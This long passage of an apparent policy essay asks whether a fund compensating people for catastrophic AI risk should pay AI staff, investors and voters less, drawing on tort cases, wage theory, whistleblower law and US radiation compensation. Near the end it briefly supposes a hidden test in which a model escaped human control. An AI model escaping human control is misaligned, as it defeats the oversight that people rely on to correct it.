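In *Smith v. Baker* (1891), the House of Lords held that a worker who knows about a danger and keeps working hasn't necessarily agreed to bear it. Smith drilled rock in a railway cutting while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew this was dangerous, and a stone fell and injured him. Lord Bramwell, dissenting, argued that if Smith had demanded and got six shillings a day instead of five because of the danger, he could hardly have sued as well. Bramwell thought it made no difference if the employer refused the extra shilling and Smith worked for five. But in that case Smith would not have been paid for the danger, and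 he might have stayed only because he needed the work.

Workers' compensation statutes made American employers pay for a wide range of workplace injuries regardless of fault, and removed the assumption-of-risk defence. In return, workers usually gave up the right to sue. A roofer who falls gets compensation even if he knew the danger. This precedent seems to fit AI staff less well, because the statutes generally cover injuries that arise out of the job. An AI catastrophe would kill an engineer and her retired neighbour alike, so her job doesn't expose her to it the way roofing exposes a roofer to falls.

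Congress abolished the assumption-of-risk defence for railway workers in 1939. Four years later, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that lazy repetition had turned the phrase "assumption of risk" into a formula for contradictory ideas (quoted in Feldman and Stein, 2010, *Assuming the Risk*). Feldman and Stein think the defence survives outside the workplace partly because industries lobby for it, as American ski resorts and their insurers did. AI developers that had to pay into a compensation fund would have a similar motive to argue that their staff and customers had accepted the risk.

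Workers can still lose on the ground that they accepted a risk if they do much more than stay in the job. George and James Shatwell were experienced shotfirers at a quarry owned by the chemical company ICI. Safety regulations and the company's instructions required them to take shelter before testing detonators. Their cable was too short, and they tested in the open instead of waiting for a longer one. The explosion injured them both. George sued ICI as responsible for James's part in the accident, but in *ICI v. Shatwell* (1965) the House of Lords held that George had accepted the risk.

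If two AI researchers broke their company's rules by switching off a monitoring system to finish an experiment sooner, they would be in much the same position as the Shatwells. If the experiment injured one of them, she could hardly blame the company for what her colleague did. Most AI staff are in a different position because the danger comes from their employer's plan, which they are following.

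### Whether salaries include a price for the risk

Economists have a theory that supports Shaw's presumption about wages. A dangerous job must pay more than an equally attractive safe one, or people who know about the danger won't take it. They call the extra pay a compensating wage differential:

extra pay = extra risk of death × value the worker places on her life

If mining adds one chance in 10,000 of dying each year, and a miner values her life at $10 million, she needs an extra $1,000 a year to accept the risk. The US government's figures for the value of a life come largely from doing this calculation in reverse, starting from wages. The theory assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from, and Shaw didn't check whether either was true of the driver in *Farwell*.

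An AI engineer may meet both conditions, but the theory still predicts no extra pay for the risk of extinction, however much it frightens her. Extra pay depends on how much more dangerous her job is than the alternative. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, she faces that 1% risk whether she works at an AI company or a bank, so the AI job adds no risk for her.

The chief scientist who could remove a tenth of the risk by resigning is an exception, but the theory predicts only $10,000 in extra pay for staying, which would be hard to detect in a package of several million dollars. AI salaries are high because companies are competing for scarce skills, so a fund can't treat AI staff like firefighters, who cannot sue over a fire caused by negligence because their pay already covers the danger.

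Some staff may demand more money because they think the work is wrong. The extra pay would be for endangering other people. It would be evidence of complicity, but it would not show that they had sold their own claim.

In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the company's stock market debut in November 2026 to make many of its employees millionaires, if not billionaires. If 5,000 staff owned only 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, they would have an average of $2 million each. Like the girl's share of the gains in the proposal by Bostrom and colleagues, this money is useful to them only if humanity survives. An engineer with $2 million in shares may not need another $100,000, but the same is true of a San Francisco landlord who has grown rich by renting flats to engineers. A fund that counts gains from AI against the engineer's claim should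 also count them against the landlord's.

### What staff know and believe

It is much easier to show that employees knew about the danger than that users did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

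In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

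Marks was giving his impression and had no survey to cite. Knowledge may also vary between companies, since Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but that OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff, and people with strong worries are probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

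A larger survey of Anthropic's staff, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff answered, which is about a quarter of the company's present workforce. The key findings don't mention catastrophic risk. They make it hard for these employees to claim that they didn't expect AI to become very powerful, but a person can expect that without expecting AI to kill anyone.

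None of this shows that staff accepted the danger. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the industry down, whereas Simons's passenger urged the driver to speed. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which suggests that some companies would prefer the whole industry to move more slowly.

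### Leaving and speaking out

Most AI researchers can leave their jobs far more easily than Lamson could. Leaving wouldn't protect them from the risk, so staying is poor evidence that they consent to it. Staying is better evidence of complicity, because someone who could easily stop helping is more responsible for continuing. Researchers are less free to leave if their visas depend on their jobs or if resigning would forfeit much of their pay.

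OpenAI once made it very expensive to leave and then criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how, in 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares that had already vested by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. NBC Los Angeles quotes a memo in which OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reports that the company also released former employees from their promises, except where the promise was mutual.

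New OpenAI staff can now leave sooner without losing all their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the company cut the minimum wait before shares vest from twelve months to six, and then abolished it. A researcher who discovers something alarming in her second month therefore has less reason to keep quiet until she has worked there a year.

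The law may not protect an employee who speaks up. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, but she disputes this. Whichever side is right, staff who watch such a dispute may conclude that speaking up is dangerous.

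California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect a capabilities researcher, who works on making models more powerful.

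A fund that reduced employees' claims because of their complicity should be careful about treating silence as complicity. A head of safety who hid a dangerous test result has little excuse, because the law protected reporting it. A junior engineer who kept quiet in 2023 because she could have lost her savings under her contract has a better excuse, although it doesn't cover whatever she continued to build.

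### The argument over working for an AI company

Some critics want the public to stigmatise people who build advanced AI, as it does the tobacco industry. Tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. AI companies' leaders acknowledge the danger, so employees can't easily plead ignorance. The critics suspect that high salaries help employees ignore their doubts. They also criticise many safety researchers, whose work they see as a way to make the companies look responsible.

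People who defend AI staff reply that most staff don't believe their work will kill anyone. On this view, an engineer who hasn't thought hard enough about the consequences of her job has a common failing and isn't unusually wicked. Calling her evil may only make her stop listening. The critics could accept all this and still say that she owes something to the people she endangers, just as a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product it made with great care.

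Companies and their staff also argue that they make AI safer. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that its competitors compete on safety too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in the same article that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Both could be partly right, since a company might improve the industry's safety practices while also speeding up the AI race.

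Suppose an engineer makes models more capable because she expects her company to be more careful than its rivals, but sees a one-in-four chance that this is a terrible mistake. She may be right to take the job, but she is still risking the lives of people who had no say. They could reasonably ask the fund to pay them before it pays her.

However, a fund is a poor way to express moral stigma. Losing a $100,000 payment would make little difference to an engineer with $2 million in shares. Denying it to all 5,000 Anthropic employees would save $500 million, or about six cents for each person on Earth. It would also treat the company's cooks the same as the people who trained its models.

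### How much different employees contribute

Employees' knowledge of the danger counts against them mainly because they help impose it on others and can't plead ignorance, which would be one of the best excuses for doing so.

As a rough illustration, suppose again that five companies contribute equally to a 1% risk of extinction, and divide one company's share equally among 5,000 employees. Each employee is then responsible for 1/25,000 of the total risk. Even if an employee was wrong to take the job, comparative fault would reduce her $100,000 claim by only $4. A researcher with a hundred times the average influence would have the same claim reduced by $400.

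The danger an average employee poses to other people is much larger. Her share, one part in 25,000 of a 1% risk, is a one in 2.5 million chance of killing each person on Earth, or about 3,300 expected deaths. If 99% of that risk would have existed without her because someone else would have done the work, she adds 33 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, that is $330 million, far more than the fund could owe her. The mutual imposition argument sets the danger a person imposes against the danger she faces, so it would eliminate an average employee's claim.

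This result is too harsh if her employer pays for the full risk. The law usually makes employers liable for harm their staff cause in the course of their work, which is why George Shatwell could sue ICI over what his brother did. As with subscribers, the fund shouldn't charge both the company and the engineer for the same danger. But if the company has paid for only a small part of the risk, as it would under a fund that yields $60 per person, there is a good case for paying the girl in Azerbaijan before the engineer.

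The case isn't equally good for all 5,000 employees, because equal division hides most of what matters.

**Executives** decide what to train and when to release it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Executives often say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had recently delayed training a model. A chief executive who can delay training by weeks has some control over the risk, and therefore a weak claim if a fund reduces any claims because of complicity.

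**Capabilities researchers** differ widely in how much they add to the danger. One may discover a training method that brings dangerous models a year closer, while another spends that year on a feature nobody uses. The first has a weak claim even if she is 25 and manages nobody. The second added little to the danger, though she intended to contribute more.

**Safety researchers** should keep their full claims if their work lowers the risk. To judge this, a fund could ask whether a researcher had the power to delay a release and whether she ever used it, because it can't rely on job titles. If executives used her reassuring test results to justify releasing a model, the fund should also ask whether she thought the results were good enough.

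**Support staff** mostly resemble ordinary subscribers. A cook or a payroll clerk keeps the company running, but neither has any say over the models, and the company could replace either within weeks. However, a security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model makes everyone safer, and a recruiter who persuades a brilliant researcher to leave her university may add more to the risk than most engineers do.

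Seniority is a reasonable guide to which claims a fund should examine. If Marks is right, senior staff take the danger more seriously, and they usually have more influence and more savings if they resign. But a senior tax lawyer may have no influence on the models. Anthropic's ordinary employees also have few formal powers, since their special class of shares carries votes only on limited matters. The fund should look for decisions that the person made or could have stopped.

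A fund judging an employee's claim should also look at what the employee did after learning of the danger. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he did not accept the risk, and he later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. But resigning doesn't undo his three years of research on training models. If his warning leads companies to slow down, he may have removed more risk than he added, but a fund deciding his claim today could only guess.

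## Judging the claims of investors and voters

In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law required the company to warn the people buying its shares, but nobody asked everyone else for consent. These buyers may be the best-warned participants outside the AI companies.

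### The loss a shareholder accepts

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

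The filing treats these dangers mainly as threats to the investor's money. It says, for example, that models may improve faster than the company can make them safe, which "could adversely affect our business". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about the risks to the rest of us.

An investor who reads the warnings and buys shares anyway accepts that she may lose her money. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 within a week of their debut, and anyone who sold then has no claim on a compensation fund for the loss. Nor would she have a claim if a regulator halted training and the shares became worthless. But buying the shares does not make AI more likely to kill her, so the purchase is poor evidence that she accepted that risk.

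Higher returns on AI shares do not compensate shareholders for the risk of human extinction. A developer might argue that they do, since investors demand higher returns from riskier shares, but investors demand extra only for losses they could have avoided by holding something else. Extinction would make shares in a soap company as worthless as shares in Anthropic, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to demand a higher return from Anthropic. A smaller catastrophe might ruin AI companies and leave soap makers in business. Higher returns could then compensate a shareholder for her lost savings, though not for her injuries.

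An investor could still weaken her claim by asking for more risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes critics' worry that the stock market will press Anthropic to beat its competitors at the expense of safety. A hedge fund manager who urges executives to skip tests so that they can release a model first resembles Simons's passenger who told the driver to speed, whereas a silent shareholder does not.

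### Whose money reaches the developer

Complicity is a better reason than acceptance to reduce an investor's claim, but investors differ greatly in what they contribute.

The founders' case is easy to judge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $29 billion at the 3 December price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They also control the company, so a fund should judge them by their decisions, as it would any other executive.

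Early investors can matter out of proportion to the money they put in. One person whom Anthropic invited to invest when it was worth about $1 billion says he refused because he didn't want to add to the risk of extinction or signal that another AI company was a good idea. A new company has few willing backers, so his refusal may have mattered, although some people thought it was pointless because others would supply the money. An investor known for worrying about safety may also help a new company recruit staff who share the worry. A venture capitalist who chose to back the company at that stage, and perhaps took a seat on its board, could have a fairly weak claim. Teachers whose pension scheme put money into the venture capitalist's fund are in a different position, because they probably never heard of the deal.

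People who bought shares in the public offering also gave the company money, but each supplied very little of the total. An investor who spent $10,000 supplied about one eight-millionth of the $81.3 billion. Suppose that buying the shares was wrong, that Anthropic adds a fifth of a 1% risk of extinction, and that the $81.3 billion made all of that addition possible. Comparative fault would then reduce the investor's $100,000 claim by a quarter of a cent.

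Someone who bought the same shares a week later gave her money to whoever sold them, and none of it went to Anthropic. Her purchase may have raised the share price a little, which makes it slightly cheaper for Anthropic to raise more money or pay its staff in shares, but she contributed much less than the first buyer did.

Another reason to leave most shareholders' claims alone is that a windfall fund takes its money from profits that would otherwise belong to shareholders. If a firm paid $488 billion for a year under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, an investor who owned a millionth of the firm would already have lost $488,000 to the fund, and cutting her $100,000 claim as well would charge her twice. This reason doesn't apply to an early investor who sold at a large profit before the fund collected anything.

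### Savers who never chose AI

Many people will become shareholders in Anthropic this month without doing anything. The company joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains that funds tracking the index will have to buy Anthropic's shares. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), those funds hold more than $800 billion. If they buy the expected $6 billion of shares, a saver with $10,000 in one of them will own roughly $75 of Anthropic.

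Indirect ownership of this kind is normal in the United States. The Investment Company Institute's *The United States at 250* says that nearly six in ten households own stocks, directly or through funds, and investment companies hold a third of all US corporate equities. The Motley Fool cites an April 2026 Gallup survey in which 58% of adults owned stock, and Federal Reserve figures showing only 37% held stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. Gallup (2026) also found that 60% had money in a retirement plan. These surveys count all shares, so they don't show how many people own part of an AI developer. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the largest companies in America, and anyone with a broad US index fund almost certainly owns some of each.

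A fund that counted all these savers as participants would reduce the claims of most American adults because they had saved for retirement. Many of them pay little attention to what they own. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, 51% said they followed the stock market not very closely or not at all.

The savers are also richer on average than people who own no shares. In Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?*, 87% of adults in households earning at least $100,000 owned stock, compared with 28% in households earning less than $50,000. But wealth is a reason to pay all rich people less, whether or not they own shares.

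If a fund reduced investors' claims at all, it could do so only above a high minimum investment. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that the richest 10% of households own about 87% of household stock wealth. A rule that applied only to people with more than, say, $10 million directly invested in AI developers would exempt nearly all savers and still cover much of the money.

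### What companies tell their shareholders

Anthropic was unusually frank in its prospectus. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies said about AI in early 2026. They chose the 100 largest by market value and another 100 at random from the next 900, collected 539 annual reports and other documents, and checked each company's documents for 24 kinds of AI risk.

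Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Only 2% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system acts against human goals or values, and none acknowledged that developers might race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Companies that build general-purpose AI did only slightly better. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so the sample excludes them. Saeri and colleagues also caution that a company may be managing a risk that it doesn't disclose. Still, the results make it hard to argue that ordinary shareholders learned about catastrophic risk from the companies they owned. A retired nurse who read her annual reports might know less about it than a neighbour who owned no shares but read a newspaper. An AI fund manager can't blame the annual reports for her own ignorance, because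 her job is to look beyond them.

### Selling shares and voting them

Suppose an investor does understand the danger and wants to reduce it. She can sell her shares or vote them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares how much good each does, using a model of companies that make money by harming outsiders. When a responsible investor sells, somebody who cares less about the harm buys the shares at a small discount. The company changes its behavior only if the discount grows large enough to hurt it.

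In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a vote matters only when it decides the result, so a shareholder compares what reform would cost her with what it would do for everyone. If she has spread her savings over many companies, reform at one of them costs her very little, and even mild concern for other people may lead her to vote for it. They conclude that if most investors are socially responsible, voting produces the best outcome for society and selling doesn't. If most are selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome.

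Extinction changes the calculation because it would also kill the shareholders. Suppose a safer plan would lower the value of Anthropic's shares by 10% and cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. A woman with $10,000 in the shares would lose $1,000. If she values her life at $10 million, the reduction in her own risk of death is worth $10,000 to her, so she should vote for the plan even if she cares about nobody else. A founder with $29 billion in shares would lose $2.9 billion, or $580 million if he ignores the 80% he has promised to give away, so he would have a selfish reason to vote against it. But he may care a great deal about other people. The calculation also assumes that rivals wouldn't take over the dangerous work.

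The woman's vote has almost no effect. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, and Lichtenberg quotes the company's statement that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes, so any influence they have comes from elsewhere, such as their business dealings with the company.

Older companies have similar arrangements. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet. In June 2026, 31% of the votes at Alphabet's annual meeting supported giving every share one vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. All ten shareholder proposals at the meeting failed.

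But ordinary shareholders share some of the responsibility with the founders. Proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% support in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. The most popular one at Amazon, about whether data centres would stop the company meeting its emissions targets, won 18.4%. A proposal to make a committee of Alphabet's board officially responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%. Shareholder proposals rarely pass at any company, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) puts the share that won a majority this year at about 7%.

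None of the proposals Glass Lewis describes was about extinction, so voting against them doesn't show indifference to it. Glass Lewis thinks investors were reluctant to overrule the board without a clear problem and a sensible solution. Savers in index funds usually don't vote, because the fund's manager votes for them. A fund that wants to hold somebody responsible for these votes should look at the managers who cast millions of them.

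### Investment as a way to share the gains

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes making investment in AI much more widely available. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government regulation, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in these companies. Foreigners would get a share of the profits and some influence, which they would probably not get from a secret national project. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than creating a new international body, because it relies on existing company law and markets.

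If the plan succeeded, owning AI shares would be one of the main ways for people to benefit from a danger they never chose. It would then be perverse for a compensation fund to pay people less because they owned shares. If it did, a government that bought AI shares to protect its citizens would reduce their claims on the fund.

The plan can't replace the fund, because people need money to invest and the girl in Azerbaijan has none. Even if someone gave everyone on Earth an equal share of Anthropic, each share would be worth about $190 at the company's current value of $1.58 trillion.

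Critics also object that the plan would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors, who may have raised the risk of extinction by starting a race. New investors would make this worse, because early investors become rich by selling to them. A government could avoid giving the companies new money by buying only shares that already trade on the market, but the sellers may include these same founders and early investors.

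Defenders reply that early investors followed the rules of the time, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their money later. They would allow higher taxes on the largest gains, such as an extra ten percentage points on income above $1 trillion. This compromise is also reasonable for a compensation fund. If an early investor has made $1 billion, denying them a $100,000 payment would barely reduce the unfairness, while a tax could raise a useful sum for people who had no part in the race.

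### Voting and consent

Elections, unlike purchases, are how a society decides which dangers to accept, but in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) the philosopher A. John Simmons denies that voting is normally consent to the result. People consent only if they deliberately give others a right that those others would otherwise lack, and a voter may just be saying which candidate she prefers. A prisoner who votes on what the prison serves for dinner hasn't agreed to be in prison. Governments also claim the same authority over people who don't vote, so that authority can't come from voting.

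A voter has hardly chosen to face a danger that her one vote barely affects, though Dorfman would allow no complaint from one who knowingly backed an unreliable politician. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that the average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose a candidate's AI policy would raise the risk of extinction from 0.9% to 1%. With the same chance of deciding the election, her vote for him would account for about a sixtieth of a cent of a $100,000 claim for exposure to that 1% risk.

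The effect on others is larger. A rise of 0.1 percentage points means 8.3 million expected deaths, so a one-in-60-million chance of causing that rise equals about 0.14 expected deaths. If the voter knew what she was choosing, she bears a serious responsibility for something that took her a few minutes.

### Responsibility for what a state does

Some philosophers think citizens share responsibility for their government's wrongs even when their votes didn't decide the election. Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that complicity is an ordinary hazard of living in a democracy, because representatives act on citizens' behalf. If a government lets AI companies endanger the world, a citizen may therefore share responsibility, and the small effect of her vote doesn't necessarily excuse her.

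In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak argues that many citizens intentionally take part in their state by obeying its laws and paying its taxes as members of it, much as Kutz's airmen took part in the raid on Dresden. When the state does wrong, these citizens can fairly share the cost of putting it right, and their shares need not match their personal blame. The argument may not apply to people whose state excludes or oppresses them, since they may not be intentional participants.

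Pasternak's account supports funding compensation from taxpayers generally, rather than reducing payments to people who voted for AI. Suppose the United States owed $100 billion to people abroad because it had failed to regulate its AI companies. It could raise the money from taxpayers, at about $290 for each of its 340 million people, without finding out how anyone voted. Americans who voted for strict regulation would pay too, which seems harsh, but they also pay for wars they voted against.

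### The 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 were a good test of whether voters could choose a level of catastrophic risk. AI was more prominent than in any previous American election, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and a voter could be angry about all of these without having an opinion about extinction.

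*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety did well. So some voters may have had a fairly clear choice between a candidate the industry liked and one it didn't. But they also had to weigh the candidates' views on issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration. Someone who voted for the industry's candidate because of his tax policy hasn't expressed a view on whether developers should risk her life.

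The winners also did not gain control of the policy. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. The election therefore fell well short of the collective consent that Häggström wants, and people outside the United States had no vote in it.

A clearer ballot, such as a referendum, could ask whether companies may train models above a certain level of capability before independent experts judge them safe. A person who read the arguments and voted yes would have taken a real position on the risk. If she wanted to run that risk for the sake of faster development, her complaint about it would be weak, but a fund still shouldn't reduce her payment.

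### Why a fund should ignore votes

The practical obstacle is that nobody else knows how she voted. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees secret ballots, which protect people from employers, landlords and governments who might punish them for how they voted. If a fund asked people how they had voted and then paid some of them less, most of those who had voted for AI would have a good reason to lie, because telling the truth would cost them $100,000.

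It would be worse if the fund could check their answers, because employers could ask to see the same records and future voters would know that one choice might cost them $100,000. US federal law makes it a crime to pay somebody to vote for or against a candidate. A fund that promised full compensation only to people who voted against AI would be doing something very similar, even if it called the money payment for a risk.

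A fund might instead use public information, such as party membership or donations. This would keep the ballot secret, but it would still punish political activity. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a new sheriff couldn't dismiss ordinary employees for belonging to the wrong party. Losing compensation for supporting the wrong AI policy would be a comparable penalty. The same constitutional rule might not bind a privately run fund, but people would have just as much reason to keep quiet about their opinions.

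This lets some people off, which is a fair complaint. A billionaire who spends $50 million to defeat every candidate who favours safety tests has done far more to increase the danger than most engineers, and his donations may be public. But to penalise him, the fund would have to decide that his politics were wrong, and people disagree about that in good faith. If Bostrom is right that delay leads to deaths, the voters who demanded a long pause may have endangered people too. A fund that penalised only one side would be taking part in the political argument, and its payments would reward whichever side won.

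Public officials are different when they carry out policy rather than argue about it. Suppose the head of a safety agency approves a model after hiding a test in which it escaped human control. The fund can reduce her payment for the same reason it would reduce an executive's, without knowing how she voted.

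## How existing schemes treat participants and bystanders

Governments have already had to decide whether people who take part in a dangerous activity should receive less compensation than people who live near it. In the United States, uranium miners once received twice as much compensation as people who lived under nuclear fallout, while passengers on private spacecraft give up legal claims that people on the ground keep. Governments did not design these schemes for a danger that participants and bystanders share equally, so the schemes can't simply be copied for AI.

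### Payments for the nuclear weapons programme

The United States carried out 100 atmospheric nuclear tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and fallout drifted over ranches and small towns. Lawsuits mostly failed, because federal law protects the government's policy decisions. Congress apologised in the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990) and offered fixed sums to people who had later developed certain diseases.

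Official accounts disagree about how much people present at the tests first received. The House Judiciary Committee's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 1999* (2000), a report on a bill to expand the scheme, gives the amount as $75,000, but Szymendera (2021) told Congress in *Statement of Scott D. Szymendera* that it was $50,000. The Act signed in October 1990 had no separate category for these people. Congress's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 2000* (2000) set their payment at $75,000.

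| Group | October 1990 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium miners | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People present at tests | No separate category | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| People living downwind | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| People living near waste from the wartime bomb project | Not covered | Not covered | At least $50,000 |

Congress didn't explain why miners got more in 1990. The most likely reason is that they breathed in more radiation, since the Act's findings mention "large doses" in the mines. Congress also found that neither the miners nor the people downwind had taken the risk voluntarily. The miners had accepted the job, but the House Judiciary Committee reports that hardly anyone warned them. Government doctors examined miners during the 1950s and told them only that they were studying miners' health.

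The miners also supplied uranium for the weapons programme that sent fallout over the people downwind, but Congress never reduced their payments for this. The scheme also covers some people who knew what they were building. Employees and contractors of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, qualify if they worked on site during one. A weapons physicist who worked at the test of his own bomb and later developed leukaemia can claim $100,000, the same amount as a downwind resident with the disease.

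In 2025 Congress raised the payments for people who were present at nuclear tests or downwind of them, as Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reported. The groups eligible for compensation still don't receive equal help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026), uranium workers automatically qualify for another $50,000 and their medical costs under a separate law. People who lived near radioactive waste get $50,000 or their unreimbursed medical expenses, whichever is greater, and if they die before claiming, their family gets only $25,000.

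The Department of Justice deducts veterans' benefits for the same illness from payments to people who were at the nuclear tests, according to its guide for claimants, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. It doesn't deduct a soldier's ordinary pay or a miner's wages. An AI fund could follow this rule by deducting anything a participant had already received for being exposed to catastrophic risk, but not her salary.

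### Why Congress stopped asking about smoking

The 1990 Act did treat some claimants worse because of their own behaviour. To qualify, a miner with lung cancer needed 200 "working level months", a measure of radiation exposure underground, if he had never smoked, 300 if he smoked and fell ill before 45, and 500 if he smoked and fell ill later. People downwind with pancreatic cancer qualified only if they weren't heavy smokers and drank little coffee. Yet Szymendera notes that a 1988 law for veterans with the same cancers had no such conditions.

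These tests treated smokers differently because smoking made it less likely that radiation had caused a particular cancer, not to punish them. But the tests required records that often didn't exist. A presidential advisory committee found no exposure measurements for 90% of the years covered at government-sponsored mines, and recommended treating smokers and non-smokers alike.

The Department of Justice proposed a more precise formula that accounted for each miner's exposure, age and smoking habits. The House Judiciary Committee objected that most claimants would lack some of the data. In 2000 Congress dropped the smoking, drinking and coffee tests and cut the exposure threshold to 40 working level months for all miners. The National Research Council's *Legislation and Compensation* (2005) credits the advisory committee with persuading the House to make the change.

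This is a discouraging precedent for a fund designed to adjust payments for each person's use of AI. If officials couldn't establish how much a few thousand miners had smoked, they would struggle to establish what billions of people knew about the risk of extinction when they started using a chatbot. AI companies keep better records than uranium mines did, but those records mostly show who paid for a subscription.

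The radiation scheme is also easier to run than an AI fund would be because it pays only for illness. Claimants must have the disease and must have worked or lived in an eligible area, but the Department of Justice doesn't require proof that radiation caused the disease. The Congressional Research Service counts just under 52,000 successful claims and $3.3 billion in payments since 1990. A fund that compensated people for exposure to AI risk would have to cover everyone on Earth, with no diagnosis to support any claim.

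### Claims after a nuclear accident

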